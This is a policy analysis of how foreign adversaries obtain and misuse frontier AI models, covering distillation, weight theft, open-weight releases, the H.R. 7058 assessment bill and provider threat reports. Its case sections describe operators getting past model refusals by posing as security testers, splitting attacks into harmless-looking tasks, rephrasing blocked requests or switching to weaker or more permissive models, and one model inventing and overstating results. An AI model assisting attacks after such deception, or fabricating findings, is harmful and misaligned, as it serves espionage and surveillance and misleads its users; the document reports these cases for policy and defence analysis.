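# Assessing the Risk of Foreign Adversaries' Access to Frontier AI Models, and the Diplomatic Responses

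## What access to a frontier model means, and which states are at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. American examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. These models can write software, analyse documents and find flaws in computer systems, which makes them useful to foreign armies and intelligence services as well as to banks and laboratories. Governments, especially the US government, therefore need to work out which models states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can each use, what that use adds to what they could already do, and how to respond.

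Much depends on where a model's weights are. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, or, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) puts it, the learned parameters that determine how the model processes information. Whoever holds them can run the model, and alter it, without its maker. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the numbers to itself and sells hosted access: customers send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, and receive only the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers for anyone to download. (A fully open-source release goes further and includes the code and the training data.)

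A provider that hosts a model can use safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks) to limit what users can do. Refusals are trained into the model, so a copy of the weights includes them, although whoever holds the copy can train them out. Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the provider's own computers, so they do not cover a copy run elsewhere.

A state's gain from access, called uplift, is how much more it can do with the model than with the best alternative it already has. A ministry that can download a good Chinese model for free may gain little from a slightly better American one, however impressive the American model looks on its own.

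Lag is a different measure, the number of months by which one group of models trails another in measured capability. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House select committee on China, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. An average over three years can hide a smaller gap in a single field. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the select committee, rejected the assumption of a safe six-month gap, particularly in cybersecurity. It pointed to an open-weight model recently released by the Chinese developer Zhipu. An American developer had found in September that this model could build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, the American maker of Mythos Preview had judged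 it too dangerous for general release.

That comparison comes from a competitor of Zhipu's, though the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, separately identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Five months is also not much less than six. More importantly, a capability that one company had held back was now free to download. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for measuring what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, since a model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not an American model is better. That is the right way to judge harm, but lag still gives a first idea of how much an American model would add for someone who already has a Chinese one.

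### Four routes to a model

The simplest route is to use a hosted model as any customer would. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), said in a joint advisory on the copying of American models that MiniMax, a Shanghai company, used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to generate, analyse and refine code for its own software. When a model is hosted, the provider can see the requests and the account that sent them, and it can refuse to answer, suspend the user or switch the model off.

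A provider often cannot tell who its users really are. The same advisory describes a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that carry requests past a provider's geographic restrictions, and resellers whose systems automatically obscure customers' details. Even a provider that wants to comply with the law can struggle to identify its users. When the Commerce Department in June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, the company disabled both models for every customer in the world because it could not verify nationalities in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

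A second route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on some of the other's abilities. The policy journal Just Security describes the technique as well established and often legitimate. The copier sends the original model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and any reasoning it can get, and trains its own model on them. The original model's weights never leave the provider. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 in this way to train its Kimi K3 model.

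In distillation, the provider still sees the requests, but each one may look ordinary, and only the pattern reveals the copying. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. Copiers respond by spreading their requests over several providers and resellers, so that no single company sees the whole pattern. Some avoid contacting the provider at all by buying other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judges that these purchases are much harder to catch than direct copying, which may be simple enough to stop.

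The teacher model's provider cannot control a student model once it exists, though the student may not be as capable as the teacher. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a carefully worded memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, which says that distillation lets foreign actors release models that *appear* to match American capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

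Theft of the weights would give an adversary the whole model. A state's hackers might break into a developer's network and copy the files, or an employee might carry them out. The developer can use its own security to detect and stop the theft only before or during it. Afterwards the thief can run the model on its own computers, if it has enough of them, and the developer gets no record of the requests. Protection against such theft looks weak. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies' defences suffice against criminals but not against skilled government hackers. The report's ratings come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and vulnerability is not evidence that anyone has taken the weights.

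The last route requires no deception, because the developer has published the model. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, citing Reuters, reports that research institutes affiliated with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, used Meta's published Llama model to build a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. A developer may be able to count downloads from its own website, but it cannot see how the copies are used or withdraw them, so its one real decision is whether to publish. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that others can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into further products without disclosing its origin, and that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

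In practice the routes overlap. NSA, CISA and FBI report that Z.AI, Zhipu's name abroad, had by mid-2026 distilled billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Zhipu also publishes weights, so a user in Tehran or Pyongyang may download a weaker form of abilities that began in an American model whose provider would have refused them an account. The timing alone is not enough to determine how much of the cyber skill in Zhipu's model came from the outputs of American models.

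### Which states count as foreign adversaries

American law has no single list of adversaries. The most relevant one here is the definition of "covered nation" in 10 U.S.C. 4872(f), because it is used in H.R. 7058, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act* (2026), a bill that would require an official assessment. The Commerce Department uses a longer list, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of foreign adversaries*, to review transactions in information and communications technology. The Justice Department has its own list, in another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, to protect government-related and bulk personal data. In October 2026, the Treasury proposed a list for American investment abroad, according to *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions* (Shalal, 2026). A December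 2025 provision in the U.S. Code, part of a plan to end the Pentagon's reliance on foreign optical glass, applies the term "covered nation" to a slightly different group.

| List | Members |
|---|---|
| Covered nations, 10 U.S.C. 4872(f) | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |
| Commerce Department, 15 CFR 791.4 | China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Nicolás Maduro |
| Justice Department data rule | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela |
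| Treasury investment rules (proposed) | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba |
| Optical-glass provision | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus |

Four states appear on every list, and the lists differ only on which others they include. Some of these differences exist because not every list has been updated. After American forces captured Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in January 2026, the Treasury removed Venezuela from its list because his government "no longer exists". The Commerce list still named him in the text current to 7 August.

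The two main lists also differ in how they change and in the findings behind them. The Commerce Secretary places a government on the department's list after finding a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to American security, and can revise the list with immediate effect and without public comment. Only Congress can change the list of covered nations. The updated text of the U.S. Code's *Acquisition of Sensitive Materials From Non-allied Foreign Nations* shows that Congress amended the section in December 2025 but kept the same four countries. The section restricts Pentagon purchases of certain magnets, tungsten, tantalum and similar materials. Congress chose the countries because it was worried about supplies, and made no finding about artificial intelligence. A state's place on that list therefore determines whether an assessment has to cover it, but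 doesn't indicate how dangerous its access would be.

### Agencies, state-linked companies and private firms

A list of states also does not show who inside a country is using the model. When the user is a military unit or an intelligence service, its connection to the state needs no proof, but attribution is difficult. Attribution means judging, with a stated level of confidence, that a particular state or group was behind an act. A hacking unit that rents accounts through a proxy looks much like any other customer of that proxy.

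A company can be easy to identify while its relationship to the state remains unclear. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it. State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House select committee on China, asked the Pentagon to add a series of firms to its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, arguing that they contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of turning civilian technology to military use. These are different kinds of link, and an assessment should give much more weight to a contract with the army than to a subsidy, because the contract shows where the company's work goes and the subsidy shows only that the state wants the company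 to succeed.

The most contested question is whether what private firms learn reaches the state. NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. CNAS would give this distinction little weight because it thinks the Communist Party collapses the boundaries between state, military and private sector. Just Security bases much of the case for government action on the danger that copied capabilities will flow to the Chinese military. Commerce's rules, which the law firm Wiley explained in *Commerce Releases Rule for Reviewing Technology Transactions*, are similarly broad. They cover anyone owned by, controlled by, or merely subject to the jurisdiction of an adversary, and the jurisdiction test alone covers every company in China.

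That approach is too blunt for an assessor, though it may be sensible for a regulator who needs a clear boundary. A government's power to demand a technology makes a transfer possible, but an assessor has to estimate how probable it is in each case. Otherwise the assessment would treat MiniMax's programmers tidying up their code the same as an army institute building an intelligence tool.

### From threat report to risk assessment

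The agencies' advisory is a good example of a threat report. It names companies, the models they drew on and the methods they used, and describes what providers should look for. A risk assessment starts from such facts and must also estimate how likely a state is to obtain and misuse a model, how much uplift it would get, how much harm would follow, and what a given response would change.

Suppose a North Korean hacking unit opens accounts with an American provider through a proxy. The likelihood of access depends on how often such attempts succeed and how long the accounts survive. The uplift is how much more the unit can do with the provider's model than with one it can download. The harm is only the additional damage, such as the extra money the unit steals. The benefit of closing the accounts is the expected harm with them open minus the expected harm after the unit switches to its next-best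 tool. That benefit must be weighed against the drawbacks, including that the provider can no longer see what the unit is asking for.

Attackers already have substitutes for American models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that in September and October 2026 an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on foreign users of American models would not have denied the attacker that tool. Broad responses also affect people who pose no threat. The American Action Forum warned that wide export controls on AI could require universities to obtain licences for their foreign students to use chips, models and cloud services.

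CNAS counted only three published Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, each weeks or months late, and urged the department to publish one within 72 hours of each model's release. Three days may be enough to test what a model can do, but estimating who will use it, what they would have used otherwise and how they would react to a ban takes longer and depends on intelligence that testing cannot supply.

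Assessors must also correct for a bias in threat reports. Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and they detect most of it through hosted access, where requests pass through their own computers. A stolen or downloaded model leaves them no such record. Counts of known incidents therefore tend to make hosted access look like the larger part of the problem, even if the more serious misuse is happening on machines that no provider can monitor.

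## The bill that would require an assessment: H.R. 7058

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act, H.R. 7058, on 14 January 2026. It would require the Secretary of State to publish a series of assessments of the risks to the United States from foreign adversaries' malicious use of generative AI. The adversaries are the four covered nations: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill is only a few pages long, and its exact wording matters because the State Department would have to do only what it requires.

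### What the State Department would have to write

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would require the Secretary of State to write the assessment in consultation with the heads of other relevant departments and agencies "as appropriate". The Secretary would therefore decide whom to consult.

The bill would require four assessments, the first due 180 days after it became law and the others annually after that. Each would cover incidents from the preceding calendar year. If the President signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the first assessment would be due in mid-June 2027 and would cover 2026. An incident in the first week of January 2027 could then go unreported until June 2028, more than seventeen months later. Zhipu's open-weight model took five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits, so adversaries' options could change several times in that period.

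The bill lists four kinds of malicious use:

- making or spreading synthetic media, including propaganda and influence operations
- improving the ability to develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping malicious cyber operations
- developing or improving other military, surveillance or intelligence capabilities

The assessment would also cover failed attempts and acts against American allies. The word "including" before the list means that officials may add other kinds of use. Because South Korea is an ally, the recent attacks on its banks with a DeepSeek-powered tool would belong in an assessment, but only if the State Department concluded that one of the four states was responsible.

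The bill defines "generative artificial intelligence applications" as models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content, such as images, video, audio and text. That phrase appears only in the clause on recommendations. Elsewhere the bill uses "generative artificial intelligence" without defining it, though officials would probably read both terms the same way. The definition covers a chatbot or a model that writes attack code, but not a system that only recognises things, such as the face recognition behind a street camera or software that picks out tanks in satellite images. The fourth category is therefore narrower than it looks, because a state can do a great deal of surveillance and targeting with systems that don't generate content.

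The bill also doesn't define "malicious," which matters most when the actor is a private company. The Commerce Department's rules on technology transactions cover anyone under an adversary's jurisdiction, but H.R. 7058 refers only to the nations themselves. The State Department could reasonably decide that Moonshot AI's training of its model on Claude's answers was neither an act of China nor malicious, and leave it out of the assessment.

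The bill requires officials to analyse "the extent to which such activities may be attributable" to specific adversaries, and they could comply by explaining that they are unsure. LegisLetter's *H.R. 7058* (2026), a summary on a bill-tracking website, overstates this as a duty to attribute the activities to them. The bill's clause is also somewhat circular. An incident belongs in the assessment only if a foreign adversary was behind it, so officials must judge who was responsible before they can start counting. Because the bill sets no standard of confidence for that judgement, one year's assessment might include every suspected case and the next year's only the proven ones. Congress could then learn very little from a rise or fall in the total.

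The assessment must also cover what the trends mean for American foreign policy, diplomatic engagement, and international norms and standards led by the United States and its allies. It must include recommendations for reducing and countering the risks. The bill does not require anyone to estimate what the recommendations would cost or how much they would help, or to act on them.

The assessment is the bill's only binding requirement. Despite its title, the bill doesn't require the State Department to conduct any diplomacy. Its passage on diplomacy is a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force. It states that the department "must take diplomatic steps", with individual countries and in larger groups, and should promote "responsible state behavior", a phrase the United Nations uses for its voluntary norms on how states act in cyberspace.

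The rules on publication are stricter. The department would have to submit each assessment in unclassified form and post it on its website. It could add a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods, so it could not move a finding there to avoid embarrassing Beijing before talks. Publication would give researchers and journalists an official account to check against their own evidence. But some details, such as how a model helped with a step in making a nerve agent, are dangerous to publish even though they reveal no intelligence sources or methods. Officials could not put such details in the annex, so they would probably leave them out, and Congress would not see them.

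Only the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees would receive the assessments. The annex would not automatically reach the intelligence committees, whose members are best placed to question it.

### Use of AI, but not access to it

H.R. 7058 applies to any generative AI, including models that adversaries build themselves. It doesn't mention frontier models, capability thresholds, how a state gets a model, or the security of weights. Both a crude fake video made with an old free tool and a break-in planned with the world's best model would count as incidents.

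Suppose that in February 2027 a Russian intelligence unit obtains the password of an engineer at an American AI company, logs in to the company's network and copies the weights of its newest model. In May the unit runs the model on its own computers and finds a flaw in the software of a port operator in Baltimore. In June it uses the flaw to stop the port's cranes for two days.

| Fact about the case | Would the bill require the State Department to report it? |
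|---|---|
| The unit used generative AI in an attack on a port | Yes, as a malicious cyber operation |
| Russia was responsible | Only the extent to which such activity may be attributable to Russia |
| The attack affects relations with Russia or work on norms | Yes, as part of the analysis of trends |
| The unit stole the weights | No, because it did not use AI in the theft |
| Which model the unit ran, and how capable it was | No |
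| Whether a free model could have found the same flaw | No |
| Whether better security would have stopped the theft | No, though officials could recommend better security |

The most serious omission is the theft. The bill covers incidents in which an adversary used or tried to use generative AI, but in February the unit stole the AI itself. If the unit had kept the weights without using them until the following January, the 2027 assessment would not have needed to mention the theft, even though Russia had gained a frontier model that no one could take back.

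A conscientious author would include most of the missing facts, which the bill allows but does not require. An assessment could comply by stating that Russian actors probably used generative AI to disrupt an American port, then adding a paragraph on diplomacy and a recommendation. A member of Congress who read that would not know how to respond, because the remedy depends on how the unit got the model and whether it needed that one. If the unit rented accounts through a proxy, the remedy might be stricter checks on customers. If it stole the weights, the developer needs better security. If it could have done the same with a free Chinese model, neither measure would have helped much, and the money would be better spent on fixing the port's software.

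The bill also mostly covers the past. Its clause on emerging trends isn't limited to the previous year, so officials could use it to discuss what is coming, but the clause still concerns how adversaries use AI. It doesn't require officials to assess what Iran could do with a model that a company plans to release next spring, which a government needs to know while it can still influence the release.

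### The case for a short mandate

One good reason to keep such a law short is that Congress amends laws slowly, so a bill that named a level of computing power or a particular test could be out of date before the second assessment. A bill limited to American frontier models would also have excluded the attacks on South Korea's banks, even though the harm to a victim doesn't depend on who made the model. H.R. 7058 covers any generative AI, so officials can assess whichever model adversaries use next.

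A long list of required contents can also produce a worse document, because officials who have to fill thirty headings may use whatever is at hand. The State Department already writes many reports for Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 7058 on the same day as a bill to let the department consolidate reports from its global health bureau, according to the Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2026). The requirement in H.R. 7058 would end after four assessments, and Congress could decide by then whether they had been useful.

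These points justify leaving out thresholds and technical definitions, but they are much less convincing as a defence of the other gaps. The bill could require assessments to include, where known, which model an adversary used, how it got that model and what it could have used instead. This requirement would take about two lines and would not become outdated. Without it, four years of assessments could give Congress a growing list of incidents and no way to tell whether American models had made any of them worse.

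Choosing the State Department to write the assessment also has advantages and problems. The department conducts the negotiations that the findings would inform, and it has its own intelligence bureau. But it doesn't test models, and it has no special access to AI companies' account data. The bill doesn't give it the power to demand information from those companies, so it would depend on what they volunteered and what other agencies shared. It also has a stake in the result, because diplomats trying to reach an agreement with China may prefer not to publish a list of Chinese operations during negotiations. The bill's loose wording on attribution would let them soften that list.

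### From a 45–0 vote to the defence bill

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 7058 without amendment on 26 March 2026, by 45 votes to none. All ten co-sponsors were Republicans, but at least 17 Democrats voted for the bill, based on LegisLetter's count of 28 Republicans and 22 Democrats on the committee. The vote shows that the idea has support in both parties, but it is weaker evidence that members had examined the details, since the bill regulates no company and authorises no spending, and the committee considered 19 other measures that day.

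A committee vote only makes a bill available for the full House to consider, and LegisLetter's summary, last updated on 21 April, showed no action on the House floor. Baumgartner then tried to speed up passage by attaching the bill to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Members often try this with smaller bills because the defence bill passes almost every year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), drafted on 16 June, would have inserted the whole of H.R. 7058 into the defence bill. The amendment kept the substance of H.R. 7058, along with a cross-reference that no longer worked. The clause on contents refers to assessments under subsection (a), which in the new version contains only the sense of Congress.

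The House did not adopt the amendment. Members could offer only the amendments printed in the House Rules Committee's report, and Baumgartner's AI text is not on the floor list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. His only amendment there adds $5 million for materials that make munitions more lethal. The House passed the defence bill without his assessment on 22 July, 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. It is unclear from the list or the vote why the Rules Committee left the text out. More than a thousand amendments competed for about 320 places, so its absence need not mean that anyone opposed it.

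The requirement in H.R. 7058 could still be added to the defence bill when the House and Senate negotiated a common version, because negotiators can add provisions that neither chamber debated. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has one division for the State Department and another for the intelligence agencies. An assessment by the Secretary of State would fit easily in the first, but the division's title doesn't show whether the negotiators included one. If H.R. 7058 has not become law in some form by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

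### Who else assesses the danger

Several other agencies already do parts of this work or may soon have to. Each year the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, publishes the Annual Threat Assessment, their joint public account of dangers to the country. AI is only one of its many subjects, along with missiles, terrorism and drug trafficking. The intelligence agencies can judge who was behind an operation better than anyone else in government, but by convention they don't recommend policy. H.R. 7058 would require the State Department to do so.

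A Senate proposal addresses access more directly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which Senator Tom Cotton reported on 20 May, is the committee's version of the yearly law for the intelligence agencies. According to Senator Bennet's office (2026), it would require the Director of National Intelligence to produce an assessment before the Commerce Department approves AI technologies for export or the government signs an AI agreement with another country. The assessment would have to cover the recipient's export controls, its ties to adversaries such as China and Russia, the likely uses of the technology, and the risk that it would be passed on.

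The advantage of this design over H.R. 7058 is that the assessment comes before the decision it is supposed to inform. If a Gulf state with close links to Beijing wanted American AI technology, officials would have to consider those links before approving the sale. But an assessment happens only when someone seeks approval or the government negotiates an agreement, so nothing would trigger one when a hacker rents an account through a proxy or a thief copies the weights.

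The defence bill may also give the Pentagon more work on AI. During debate, the House adopted by voice vote several AI amendments on the Cloakroom's list. One would require a report on AI-powered attacks and fraud against the armed forces that also evaluates how foreign adversaries use AI for surveillance and targeting. Another would direct the Pentagon's chief AI office to prioritise tracking Chinese AI capabilities. A third would have the department examine whether existing security frameworks for AI data centres adequately protect against espionage by hostile states. This third amendment addresses the security of model weights, or at least of the buildings where developers keep them, and H.R. 7058 has no comparable provision.

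The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is responsible for testing the models. It can compare a Chinese model with an American one on a set of cyber tasks, which provides the evidence an assessor needs to estimate uplift. A separate House bill, H.R. 9363, would assign CAISI work on foreign AI systems. That bill would concern the models themselves, while H.R. 7058 concerns what four states do with any model they can get.

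Some bills on "adversarial AI" address a different danger. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) describes a proposal to list AI that foreign adversaries produce and restrict federal agencies' use of it. This would protect the agencies from Chinese software but would not limit what China can do with American models or its own.

In the Baltimore case, the AI company would have the record of the February login, the intelligence agencies might be able to identify the unit, CAISI could test whether a free model finds the same flaw, and the port operator would know what the two days had cost. H.R. 7058 would give the Secretary of State a reason to collect all four pieces of evidence, but the Secretary would only be required to consult other agencies. Neither the AI company nor the port operator would have to answer the Secretary's questions.

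## State-backed users of American hosted models

Most public evidence about how foreign states use American AI comes from the companies that host the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish periodic reports on users they have caught breaking their rules, and each company chooses which cases to describe. Anthropic picks the most notable and novel ones, so its reports are a poor guide to typical misuse, but they show in some detail what state-linked users ask a model to do, which outsiders could hardly learn otherwise.

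### The November 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002 (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

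The operators had built a system around the programming tool Claude Code. It split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack or the choice of which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

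Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing their clients' defences. Splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless on its own also helped them.

Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of the requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each one. The estimate excludes the work of building the attack system. It also doesn't measure uplift, since the attackers might have managed the same break-ins with more staff or a different model. Claude mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools.

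Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards Anthropic improved its filters for cyber misuse and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

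The bans cut the group off from those accounts but may not have ended the spying. Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term work, and only the victims could shut off that access.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside security researchers criticised the report for giving them too little to check. A company that exposes a hacking operation normally publishes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints. Defenders can search their own systems for these traces, and other researchers can use them to check the company's account. Anthropic published none, and it didn't name the victims or explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state.

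The critics also complained that Anthropic was reporting on itself. The company sells Claude, and an account of Claude doing the work of a team of skilled hackers also advertises the model's abilities. The report ends by encouraging security teams to use AI for defence, a market Anthropic serves.

Both complaints have partial answers. Traces of common open-source tools would not have pointed to this group in particular, although the internet addresses it used might have. Anthropic shared information privately with the authorities and some of the affected organisations, who could compare it with their own records. A company interested only in advertising would have had little reason to disclose that its model had invented results, or that most of the 30 attacks had no confirmed success.

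The report is fairly good evidence that a capable group used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign. The evidence that the group worked for China is weaker, because readers have only Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic's next major threat report, in September 2026, was more open, with technical indicators for many of its cases.

### Cyber operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the best-documented Russian case. Between December 2025 and August 2026, a group of hackers planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Their targets included ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system.

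The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker then had to build new ones. Automated rewriting could, at least in theory, eliminate that delay.

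Anthropic's findings match public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers also described one of the group's methods, which was to infect hotel guests' devices through the hotels' Wi-Fi.

There is much less public evidence on North Korea. Google found that UNC2970, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had used Gemini to gather intelligence on targets and support its operations, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. This fits a wider pattern that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described in February, in which attackers used AI to become more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale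 use.

North Koreans also take remote technology jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes accounts that used the company's models to prepare what looked like fraudulent applications for such jobs. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. None of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves North Korea, which could mean that North Korean hackers prefer other models or that Anthropic hasn't caught them.

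Non-state hackers now work much the same way as the Chinese group did in 2025. Anthropic found that criminals and a lone French-speaking activist had attacked many victims at once, in some cases with freely downloadable attack software. A state that already employs skilled hackers may therefore gain less from a hosted model than a criminal without such staff.

### Influence operations

Providers have reported many cases of propaganda, but most reached few people. Providers often grade such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material confined to a single platform, to six, for the greatest public impact. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. The other criticised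 American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI placed the activity in category one, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One user asked ChatGPT for seven short posts, and OpenAI later found six of them on X, each published by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote all six in response to one request, so the size of each account's audience probably explains the difference.

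The Russian operation with the widest reach in Anthropic's report worked through Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner mercenary group created in 2017. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used the model to turn pro-Russian talking points into daily material for the station. Anthropic placed the campaign in category four. The operator used the model to produce cheap scripts, staff contracts and a scoring system for deciding which journalists to dismiss, but the campaign owed its audience to the station.

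Such cases keep appearing. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. Propaganda would probably rank as a leading danger by number of cases but much lower by audience size. H.R. 7058 would require the State Department to cover these activities, but not to report how many people they reached.

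### Surveillance and military uses

The best-documented Iranian case concerns surveillance. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units, which it associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. That unit used Claude to help analyse 155,216 posts on X and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit used Claude to build software, including a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but secretly collected people's identities from social networks.

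Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but it helped with much of the software. A request for code that reads names from a web page looks the same whether it comes from a marketing firm or a security service. H.R. 7058 would cover such a case because the unit used generative AI to develop a surveillance capability, even though the finished extension generates no content.

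Chinese users linked to police and state security bodies used Claude for more routine work. One local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual teaching its staff to do the same. A student at a police academy asked for a report on people who might cause unrest, and Claude refused. After the student rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for what the Chinese authorities call "control". Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had performed unevenly.

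The military cases mostly involve people who were already experts and wanted to build software faster. A Chinese researcher with links to institutions such as the army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build about 16 programs for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and several air bases. The researcher was also running another model on an internal network, so losing Claude would not have left the project without AI.

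An Iranian user drew on public photographs, ship signals and satellite imagery to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces. A team in Russia developed software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets and detonate without human approval. The team had tested parts of it on real electronics. Anthropic concluded that the team's members were freelancers, but could not verify their claim to have received money from the defence ministry.

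It is hard to tell from these cases whether any weapon became more effective. Anthropic knows of a field test in only one case, involving a group in northern Yemen that the company didn't link to any state. The group fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is the least public evidence about the weapons that could do the most damage. When Anthropic published five cases of possible biological misuse in September 2026, it believed it was the first company to release such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the users' countries and institutions, so readers can't tell whether any of them worked for one of the four covered nations. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

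In one case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but can also help someone create one. Anthropic's filters blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. The company judged that the models had provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

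Another case shows how limited such filters can be when users have a choice of providers. A filter blocked a grant application for research, planned at a military institute, that was intended to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of scientists covert access to American models. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days and then redirected biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

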